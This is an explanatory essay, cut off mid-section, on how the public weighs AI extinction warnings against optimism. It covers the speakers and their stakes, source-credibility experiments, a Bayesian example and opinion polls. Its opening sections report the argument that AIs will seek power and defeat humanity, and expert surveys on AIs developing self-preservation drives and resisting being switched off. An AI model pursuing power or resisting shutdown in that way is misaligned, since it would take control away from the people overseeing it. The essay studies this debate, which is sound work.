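# How the public receives extinction warnings and optimism about advanced AI, and how much the speaker's credibility matters

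## The two positions and the people who speak for them

The public hears two competing predictions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One is that AI could kill humanity or permanently take control from it. The other is that AI will bring large gains in health, wealth and knowledge, and that the danger of extinction is small or manageable. Both concern AI that does not exist yet, in particular superintelligence, which would outdo the best human minds at nearly everything. The public cannot check either prediction, so people have to judge it partly by who makes it. Some of the speakers run AI companies, invest in them, work for them or have quit them. Others are academics, campaigners or politicians. Most of these speakers stand to gain or lose something if audiences believe them.

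### The extinction case

In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence warning that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, also signed.

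*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains how extinction would come about, which the signatories did not do. The two lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on the problem for decades. They hold that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals of their own, that these goals will put the AIs in conflict with people, and that people will lose. The usual argument for the first two steps is that training a model to reach many different goals in many different settings teaches it to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and that the model will keep seeking power in the real world at humanity's expense. On their campaign page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that this holds for anyone, anywhere, who builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, and that they "do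 not mean that as hyperbole". They want an international treaty to ban it. Others who share the fear ask for less. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, to delay superintelligence until 2040.

The argument has critics among people who take the danger seriously. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, objects in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that it mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He says the argument depends on a hidden assumption that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas real models behave more like a mixture of humanlike characters picked up from human writing. He keeps a weaker version of the worry, which is that AI systems are hard to predict, some of their odd behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and in a powerful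 enough system that could threaten everyone. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to make an AI pursue the aims its makers intend, whether a hostile AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

### The abundance case

Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He argues that slowing AI kills patients whom AI would have saved, and Fortune (2023) quoted him calling such deaths "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his claim that medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could do together. He also treats extinction warnings as an enemy. 404 Media reported that he lists "existential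 risk", along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics", among the names for a "demoralization campaign" against technology.

The most detailed optimistic case comes from Amodei, who also warns of catastrophe. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he asks how much faster science would go with millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate. He reasons that a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing, drive most progress in biology, that small groups of very skilled people tend to make them, and that many could have been made years earlier. More intelligence should therefore produce more of them, perhaps ten times as many per year. He doesn't expect a hundredfold gain, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to wait for others. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century", with 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. It might bring cures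 or prevention for nearly all infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He calls these guesses, and they describe a world in which "everything goes right".

That condition separates Amodei from optimists who dismiss the danger outright. Stephen Messer (2026) told Fortune readers in *The death of humanity* that extinction "is not coming" and that everyone who tells that story "is selling you something".

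### A label, and speakers on both sides of it

People who issue extinction warnings rarely call themselves "doomers", and TechTarget found the word used more often as an insult than as a self-description. Political opponents have taken it up, and the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) traces it to super PACs (political spending groups) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of the technology. By September 2026 the word was appearing in ordinary news headlines, such as Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026).

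The two groups overlap a good deal, although the label suggests they are separate. Amodei opens his 2024 essay by denying that he is a "doomer". He thinks most people underestimate both how good and how bad the outcome could be, and says he works on the dangers because they stand between humanity and the good future. In his 2026 essay he uses "doomerism" to criticize people who think about AI risk in "a quasi-religious way". Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement, yet Chris Lehane, his company's chief global affairs officer, has blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" for a Molotov cocktail attack on Altman's home.

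Company heads even estimate the probability of catastrophe, which researchers call "p(doom)". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, and Amodei has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures are not directly comparable, because things could go very badly without humanity going extinct. People outside the field also interpret them differently. Axios notes that a researcher may say "10%" to express great uncertainty about something unprecedented, while nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

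### Positions outside the pair

Some critics reject the choice between the two predictions and say the harms that matter are already here. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, names data centres and the use of AI in war, and says the argument over apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from both while executives get rich. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), adds the charge that such warnings are advertising, which became a separate public dispute in the autumn of 2026. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to one coherent set of technologies, which would leave both predictions without a clear subject. She also argues that the scientists who coined the term for a grant proposal in the 1950s were already using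 it as marketing.

Others accept that AI will transform society but dispute how quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and criticised both utopians and dystopians for treating it almost as a separate species. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts people on two axes: how seriously they take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the things that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and organisational inertia. According to the paper, many AI company heads take the power seriously but neglect the obstacles. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to keep society safe. People in the opposite quadrant, who take the obstacles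 seriously but not the power, treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

Kapoor and colleagues place themselves on the chart where both concerns are high. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. In medicine, for example, if clinical trials delay new cures more than drug discovery does, the useful question is how to make trials faster while keeping them safe. They are a little hard on Amodei when they cite his "compressed" century as an instance of neglect, since he lists slow experiments, missing data and clinical trials among the limits on what intelligence can do. Unlike them, he expects intelligence to get around most of those limits within a few years.

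### What the speakers stand to gain or lose

Listeners who cannot test a claim often ask what the speaker stands to gain from it, and research on source credibility examines this habit in detail. The table sorts the main kinds of speaker by the interests that come with their position. Having an interest does not show that a speaker is motivated by it, since a person with shares in an AI company may still say exactly what he or she believes.

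| Speaker | Examples | What they may gain | What they may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company heads | Altman, Amodei, Musk | Investment, customers, influence over the rules | Customers and freedom of action, if a warning leads to strict limits |
| Investors | Andreessen; Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, early investors in Anthropic | Returns on their holdings | Returns, if rules or public anger slow the industry |
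| Academics | Hinton, Bengio, Bender, Narayanan | Attention, research money, a voice in policy | Scientific reputation, if events prove them wrong |
| Current employees | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | Influence inside the company, often a rise in the value of their shares | Their job and standing with colleagues |
| Former employees | Jacob Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jeffrey Ladish | Freedom to speak, an audience, a new career | Salary, inside access, old friendships |
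| Campaigners | Yudkowsky and Soares, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI | Donations, followers, new laws | Support, if the danger comes to seem remote |
| Politicians | Senator Bernie Sanders, Sacks | Votes, donors, a cause | Votes and donors on the other side |

Company heads have business reasons both to warn about AI and to avoid doing so. A warning may frighten customers and invite regulation, which would make it a statement against the speaker's interest. It may also make the product sound powerful, or lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Praising the benefits can also hurt a company head's credibility. Amodei said in 2024 that he talks more about risks partly because AI companies that dwell on benefits "can come off like propagandists".

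Leaving a company removes some of a speaker's conflicts of interest, but not all of them. Hinton retired from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely (Fortune, 2023). Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a post accusing the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and kept his job. Axios described Anthropic as weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

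Several of these groups have financial ties. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Tallinn, an early figure at Skype, are the most influential donors to the movement that warns about AI, and both invested early in Anthropic. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Inquirer that advocates are not raising the alarm to help AI companies, but he sees "a real risk" that many are too close to them. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, blamed the funding of both camps for polarising the field and drawing attention away from civil rights.

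Campaigners also rely on other people to make their case. ControlAI, a British group that wants to prevent superintelligence, cites Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on its website as witnesses to the danger. It also pays popular video makers. The Inquirer reported that all the videos on the group's own channel got about 8,000 views over 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. The creators it pays may not share its view. Hank Green, who accepted its sponsorship, said he leans toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

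### Why nobody can simply ask the experts

Lay people can't simply defer to the specialists on AI risk, as they can on many scientific questions, because the specialists disagree widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun puts it below 1%.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tries to explain the gap. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives each profession's average rating for five of the statements.

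| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-beating AI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
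| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and they thought the risks were overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will try to preserve itself. Field also found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea, central to the extinction case, that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the idea worried somewhat more, and Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments.

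His data give that suggestion only modest support. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry about AI may also have led people to learn the term, since those who already worry have more reason to read about its dangers. There were very few safety researchers (their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests seven people), and most came from the fellowship that funded the study. About nine in ten of those invited did not answer, and the people most interested in the subject may have been the most likely to reply.

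Even so, the survey shows that either side can cite "most experts". The Inquirer reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. Field found that 77% want technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. Both can be true, because a person may think a danger is distant or unlikely and still want someone to work on it. An earlier and much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Field cites, falls between the two, with roughly 40% of respondents giving catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%. All these answers predate the advances of 2026, and the view that powerful AI is too far away to worry about may have weakened the most since then.

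## How listeners judge a speaker: theory and laboratory findings

Source credibility has two parts. Expertise is how much the audience thinks a speaker knows about the subject, and trustworthiness is how far it thinks the speaker will tell the truth. A speaker can have one without the other. Most people would accept that the head of an AI company knows a great deal about AI but may doubt that he will tell them all of it, while a friend may be honest but know nothing about AI. Psychologists have studied how listeners weigh expertise and trustworthiness since the 1940s, but mostly with topics far from AI, so their experiments are better evidence about how people judge speakers in general than about how they judge Altman or Yudkowsky.

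### Oppenheimer and Pravda

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave a history class at Yale a booklet of four short articles on current controversies. One article was about whether a practicable atomic-powered submarine could yet be built. In some booklets it was attributed at the end to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime work on the atomic bomb, and in others to Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Each article had a version for and a version against, which used much the same facts and could plausibly have come from either source. In a survey five days earlier, which the students had no reason to connect with the booklets, 94% of them had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had rated Pravda trustworthy.

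The main analysis used the 61 students who attended all three sessions. The table gives the share of cases in which a student's opinion moved toward the article, minus the share in which it moved away.

| Topic | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic submarines | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Blame for the steel shortage | 22.9% | −3.8% |
| Antihistamines without a prescription | 22.6% | 13.3% |
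| The future of cinemas | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| All four, straight after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| All four, four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |

The students learned about the same amount from trusted and distrusted sources, answering 84% and 82% of quiz questions correctly. They understood what Pravda said but didn't believe it. The exception was the topic of cinemas, on which a syndicated film-gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine, perhaps because students thought the columnist knew something about films.

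What the students already believed mattered about as much as who was speaking. When a trusted source argued for an opinion they already held, 72% of students thought the facts justified the conclusion. Only 37% thought so when a distrusted source argued for an opinion they did not already hold. The figure was 50% when a trusted source argued for an opinion they did not already hold, and 51% when a distrusted source argued for one they did. So whether listeners already fear AI may affect how convincing they find a warning about as much as whether they trust the speaker.

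By the fourth week the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Hovland and Weiss proposed that students forgot the articles at the same rate whoever had written them, but gradually stopped connecting the argument with its author. On this account, the trusted sources lost influence through ordinary forgetting, while the distrusted ones gained it because the reason for rejecting them no longer came to mind. Psychologists call this gain the sleeper effect, and later researchers often failed to reproduce it. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues (1988) found it mainly when people learned who the speaker was after taking in the message, as in the Yale booklets. A headline that opens with an executive's name identifies the speaker first.

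Hovland and Weiss also expected no such fading when a person is so closely linked to a position that thinking of the issue brings that person to mind. That may apply to Yudkowsky, whose name many readers know only because of his warning. They acknowledged another gap in their experiment, which had no neutral source for comparison, so they could not tell whether Oppenheimer's name had increased persuasion or Pravda's had reduced it.

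### Partial knowledge and partial candour

Listeners can doubt a speaker because they suspect he has seen only one side of an issue and sincerely believes it, or because they suspect he knows better and isn't saying so. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment in which Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated these suspicions. Students read about a small western town whose main industry was polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of strict controls. Some students learned that he had worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. The experimenters also varied whether his audience was company workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

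When the lawyer's message matched his background, students thought him sincere but took his view of the facts to be slanted, which the psychologists called a knowledge bias. When his message suited his audience, students suspected he was telling people what they wanted to hear, a reporting bias, and rated him insincere. Both suspicions made the speech less persuasive. It persuaded best when neither his background nor his audience would have led anyone to expect his message. Listeners can attribute an expected message to the speaker's job rather than to the facts, but when his job should have led him to say the opposite, the facts are the most likely explanation left.

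Wood then tested the knowledge bias again, with 288 students who read an interview about whether to restrict pornography on campus. When the interviewee departed from his known views on free speech, readers thought him less biased, though no more sincere, and attributed his position more to the factual evidence. They also thought him less objective when he took an extreme position than when he took a moderate one, which may also apply to speakers who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%. The thesis's results and discussion sections report opposite effects on readers' own opinions, so it is better evidence about how people judge a speaker than about whether that judgment changes their minds.

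Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) argue that listeners perceive bias and untrustworthiness separately, but that researchers have conflated them. Critics in the AI debate often do the same. A sceptic can grant that Yudkowsky means every word while thinking that his decades of work on the danger have narrowed his view. The same sceptic may believe that Altman sees the whole picture but tailors what he says to investors or senators. Showing that Yudkowsky earns little from his warnings would answer only a doubt about his honesty.

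Expertise can't simply make up for bias, either. In five experiments, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked people to value used cars using estimates from advisers who knew more or less about mechanics and who were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller, or neutral. Expertise amplified the influence of an adviser's estimate. Listeners who know which way an adviser leans can correct for it, as a buyer does by assuming a car is worth less than the seller's friend says. This is harder with AI because listeners disagree about which way speakers lean. Some think company heads exaggerate the danger, and others think they play it down.

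### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is one that appears to disadvantage the speaker. The classic test is by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966), who compared a criminal with a prosecutor. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes the study's best-known result, that the criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. He did at least as well as the prosecutor, although listeners did not come to think him more respectable. When he argued for weaker law enforcement, which would have benefited him, he persuaded few people.

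That result seems to fit an AI executive who warns about AI, or a researcher who resigns over it. But a person who resigns goes against both his own interest, by giving up his salary, and his group's, by turning on his colleagues, and listeners treat the two differently. In *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) had 66 students read the opening of an essay by a student named Bill Johnston about who should receive a scholarship. In one version, Johnston was a finalist and argued either for himself or for a rival. In another, he was a Black student who argued either for minority students or for the children of alumni. The participants, who belonged to neither group, rated his trustworthiness from −3 to +3.

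| What Johnston argued for | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Himself | 0.83 |
| A rival finalist | 1.86 |
| His own group | 1.36 |
| Another group | 0.87 |

Johnston seemed more trustworthy when he gave up the money, but not when he passed over his own group. The small drop in the last two rows could be due to chance. A repeat with 48 students, in which the writer's own group was sometimes alumni children, also found no difference (1.38 and 1.42). Petty and colleagues suggest that people have mixed feelings about someone who argues against his own side, because he looks both impartial and disloyal.

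Those mixed feelings made people read more carefully. Earlier studies had found that once people decide a speaker is honest, they pay less attention to what he says, particularly if they don't much enjoy thinking. In a second experiment with 288 students, a writer who argued for a group other than his own surprised readers and had the reverse effect, so the strength of his arguments made more difference to their opinions. If that carries over, listeners who regard a departing researcher mainly as someone who has broken ranks won't trust him more for it, but they will check his reasons, and he will persuade them only if those reasons are good.

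These studies used small samples of American undergraduates judging a stranger they had only read about. None of them had heard anyone else explain Johnston's motives, whereas every prominent speaker on AI has their motives explained by other people.

### Noticing the attempt to persuade

Listeners also have theories about persuasion itself. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) described how people learn over time what sellers want and what tactics they use, and draw on that knowledge when they think someone is trying to persuade them. For example, once a customer trying on a coat recognises a shop assistant's compliment as part of the sale, the compliment stops being pleasant and the customer starts judging the assistant as well as the coat.

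Recognizing persuasion tactics usually makes people more resistant. A meta-analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace (2021)*, reports that in most studies it led people to defend themselves more and to think less of what the seller was doing, though the results vary considerably. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues found a similar pattern across 61 papers on sponsored content, where telling audiences about the sponsor lowered credibility and raised resistance. This is relevant to the video makers ControlAI pays. But *Beyond Skepticism (2016)* disputes the assumption that knowing about tactics always goes with distrusting the people who use them, since people also know which tactics honest sellers use. For example, customers may reasonably take a long guarantee as a good sign, even though the shop offers it to persuade them.

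Persuasion knowledge can make listeners distrust a statement against interest. A used-car dealer who points out a scratch seems honest because the admission could lose him money, but a customer who has met the trick before will suspect that he mentions the scratch to make his praise of the engine more believable. Critics who accuse AI companies of hype make a similar argument, that when a company calls its own product dangerous, it seems to be hurting itself but is really advertising the product's power. Neither the criminal experiment nor the scholarship experiment allowed for this suspicion, because in both of them everyone could see what the speaker stood to lose.

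All of these effects probably depend on how much the listener cares. Chaiken (1980) found that people who felt involved in an issue responded to the number of arguments and not to how likable the speaker was. People with less at stake relied more on simple cues about the speaker. Extinction would affect everyone, but if the danger seems remote, people may treat it like an issue that doesn't affect them.

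### What a warning is worth: a worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, makes these ideas more exact. Under the rule, how much a warning should change a listener's belief depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger. Out of 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100 and not in the other 900. A fairly well-informed speaker would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.4 if it were not, giving 80 correct warnings and 360 false ones. The danger is therefore real in 80 of the 440 cases where the listener hears a warning, or about 18%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

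| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Belief in the danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from a fairly well-informed speaker | 0.8 | 0.4 | 18% |
| A warning from a salesman who gains by it | 0.8 | 0.7 | 11% |
| A warning that costs the speaker a great deal | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% |
| A reassurance that the speaker would give almost regardless | 0.9 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
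| A reassurance from someone who usually warns | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2% |

The salesman's warning barely changes the listener's estimate, although he is just as likely as the well-informed speaker to warn of a real danger. He would probably have given the same warning if there were no danger. A sincere campaigner who sees danger everywhere could be just as likely as the salesman to warn in each case, and a careful listener should then change their estimate just as little, however honest the campaigner is. The costly warning is strong evidence because people so seldom give one without cause. Although the speaker stays silent in half of the cases where the danger is real, the warning raises the listener's estimate from 10% to slightly above 50%.

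Much of the public argument about AI is in effect about the third column. Two people can hear Amodei say the same sentence and agree on how likely he would be to say it if AI were dangerous, but disagree about what he would say if it were safe. One may then put the chance that AI is dangerous at 18% and the other at 11%, without either reasoning badly. They would need evidence about his motives to settle the matter, which is one reason people arguing about AI so quickly start arguing about the speakers.

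Additional speakers add evidence only if they judge independently. Two independent warnings from well-informed speakers would raise the listener's estimate from 10% to about 31%. If the second speaker relies only on the first speaker's warning, the estimate stays at 18%. A statement with hundreds of signatures counts as somewhere between one independent warning and hundreds, and a listener who believes that the signatories share employers, funders or friends will put it near the lower end.

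Real listeners do not do this arithmetic. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, the students' distrust of a source had stopped affecting their opinions within a month, although most of them could still name the source when asked. Bayes' rule gives no reason for that change. The calculation is still useful as a standard for how much a given suspicion should weaken a warning. In it, even the salesman's warning raises the listener's estimate by a point, so distrusting a speaker does not justify believing the opposite of what he says.

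### Why people may trust bad news more than good

How much a warning or reassurance counts as evidence depends on whether the speaker would have said it anyway. The table contains a strong warning and a very weak reassurance, but its last row shows that a reassurance can also be powerful evidence when it comes from a habitual worrier. Several psychologists have argued, however, that bad news has an advantage of its own.

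In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, Paul Slovic (1993) asked students how imaginary news events at a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad events lowered trust by more than good events raised it. Slovic called this the asymmetry principle and gave several reasons for it. An accident is a definite event, while safe management is a long run of days on which nothing happens. People also tend to find those who bring bad news more credible than those who bring good news. Distrust also persists because people who distrust an organisation avoid the contact that might have changed their minds.

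Slovic's events tested trust in the managers, whereas *Better Negative than Positive?* (Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich, 2001) tested belief in the news itself. It found that people had more confidence in research that reported a health danger than in research that reported none. This is partly reasonable, because one well-run study can show that a substance does harm, but no single study can show that it never will. People may also be considering the consequences of a mistake, since ignoring a true warning is often worse than heeding a false one. That would be a good reason to act on a warning, but it doesn't make the warning more likely to be true.

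Later work supported the pattern but narrowed its scope. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004) asked people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that bad events changed trust more than good ones did. Because most of the British public already disliked such food, Poortinga and Pidgeon also looked separately at people with different attitudes. People with clear views, for or against, gave more weight to events that fitted those views. Bad events had the larger effect mainly among people in the middle. Mathew White and colleagues (2003) had likewise traced much of the effect to prior attitudes. Both results agree with what Hovland and Weiss found half a century earlier about welcome and unwelcome conclusions.

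So the asymmetry should help extinction warnings most among people who have not made up their minds about AI. Even for this group, the experiments are an imperfect guide, because they compare reports of danger with reports of safety, whereas AI optimists mostly promise benefits such as cures, wealth and longer lives. A person can believe both the promise of a cancer cure and the warning. The health studies also concerned moderate risks that scientists had measured, but no study has measured the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone.

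### Predictions for executives, academics and people who resign

These theories predict that company heads will change few minds by praising AI, because listeners expect praise from people in their position, as with the reassurance in the worked example. The theories conflict about warnings from company heads. If listeners think a warning loses the company customers and invites regulation, the speaker resembles Walster's criminal and the warning should be unusually persuasive. If they think it is marketing, persuasion knowledge applies and the warning should do little, or even count against the speaker. An experiment could decide between these accounts by giving everyone the same warning, but telling some people that it had hurt the company's business and others that it had raised the company's valuation. The accounts also differ about repetition. Each further warning from an executive whose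 company keeps growing makes it harder to believe that warnings hurt the company.

Academics should be more persuasive than executives, whether they warn or reassure, because they have the expertise without such an obvious stake in the answer. Listeners are most likely to suspect them of partial knowledge. Hinton has an advantage here because his warning reflects badly on his own life's work, while a researcher who entered the field because of the danger is saying what anyone would predict. For the same reason, a public reassurance from a well-known AI safety researcher would carry far more weight than one from LeCun, whose optimism is already familiar. Academics also contradict each other, and a listener who hears two equally credible experts disagree may keep the view he started with.

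People who resign have the strongest claim to have made a sacrifice for what they say. Petty and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit depends on which part of the story listeners notice. A report that Coxon gave up a salary should raise trust in him, while a report that he turned on his former colleagues should leave trust about the same but make people examine his arguments more closely. A resignation can also launch a book or a new organisation, and Friestad and Wright's model implies that listeners who think of this will wonder whether it was a sacrifice. Staff who criticise their company and stay, as Hubinger did at Anthropic, risk their jobs but still hold their shares, so one listener can see courage and another a financial stake.

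## Surveys of what people believe about AI's dangers and benefits

What people already believe about AI probably affects how they receive a warning, as prior opinions did for the Yale students. Pollsters have asked about those beliefs since at least 2020, mostly in the United States. A poll can show how many people gave an answer in a given week, but not why they gave it or whose warning or promise persuaded them. Published figures on extinction range from 16% to 73%, largely because pollsters ask different questions.

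### American opinion in the autumn of 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, has the highest figure, with 73% of American adults concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat). Another 25% had little or no concern. When asked to compare two dangers, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own, the danger Yudkowsky and Soares warn of. Even if everyone in that 33% was also among the 73%, more than half of the 73% did not choose autonomous AI as the greater worry.

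Two weeks earlier, Public First had surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. News reports rounded the total, 63%, up to two-thirds. Without the "moderate" answers, it is 37%.

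CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were optimistic about scientific advances and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

General unease about AI is older than these polls. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% by August 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years. Worry about extinction also barely changed over that period, at 46% in one YouGov poll in April 2023 and 45% in another three years later. So up to the spring of 2026, repeated public warnings from eminent people such as Hinton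 and Bengio had not visibly raised the number of worried Americans. The warnings may still have had an effect, since reassurances and everyday use of chatbots could have offset it.

### How the wording changes the answer

The YouGov and Quinnipiac questions seem to be about the same fear, but their results differ by 28 points. From 31 March to 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 45%, compared with Quinnipiac's 73%.

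Part of the 28-point gap arises because YouGov offered a "not sure" option, which 18% chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Among people who took a side, 54% were concerned in the YouGov poll and 74% in the Quinnipiac poll, so the "not sure" option accounts for roughly eight points of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from the verbs in the questions. Something can "potentially threaten" survival without ending the human race, so Quinnipiac's question is easier to say yes to.

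The polls were also six months apart, with a wave of warnings in between, but timing can't explain the whole difference. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found concern among 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives. Both figures are below Quinnipiac's for the whole public.

Other pollsters have asked different questions. The Argument, an online magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). YouGov (2025) showed 1,128 citizens a list of eleven possible causes of human extinction and let them choose up to three. A 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported by Business Insider, asked people to agree or disagree with a statement.

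| What people were asked | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026, in The Express Tribune | 63% |
| Agree that AI poses an existential threat to humanity | Reuters/Ipsos, 2023, in Business Insider | 61% |
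| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | YouGov, spring 2026 | 45% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026, in Jain | 27% |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |

One person could give several of these answers without changing her mind. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% could tell YouGov that she is very concerned, because everyone's life is at stake, tell Public First that the risk is moderate, and tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely. "Concerned" covers both how probable she thinks extinction is and how bad it would be, while "likely" refers only to the probability.

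Changing "concerned" to "likely" doesn't always lower the figure, though. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 citizens both questions and found 46% at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity and 44% who thought it at least somewhat likely. "Somewhat likely" is vague, and some people may use it for anything they can imagine happening. Asking for a number would help, but pollsters seldom do. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, did use a scale from 0 to 100, but its question was about "significant harm to humanity" from advanced AI built without proper safeguards, a much weaker claim than extinction. Half of Americans thought such harm very likely.

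Naming a cause also raises worry. In the 2023 poll, 43% of respondents were concerned that the human race might end for any reason, yet 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, since it covers every cause, including nuclear weapons. People seem to need a specific danger in mind before they worry. AI ranked fifth of the nine dangers in the poll, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

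Agreement bias probably raised the Reuters/Ipsos figure of 61%, because some people agree with whatever statement they are shown. YouGov, which used a scale, found 46% that same spring. The two questions also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the 15-point gap comes from the bias.

### Worry that people don't volunteer

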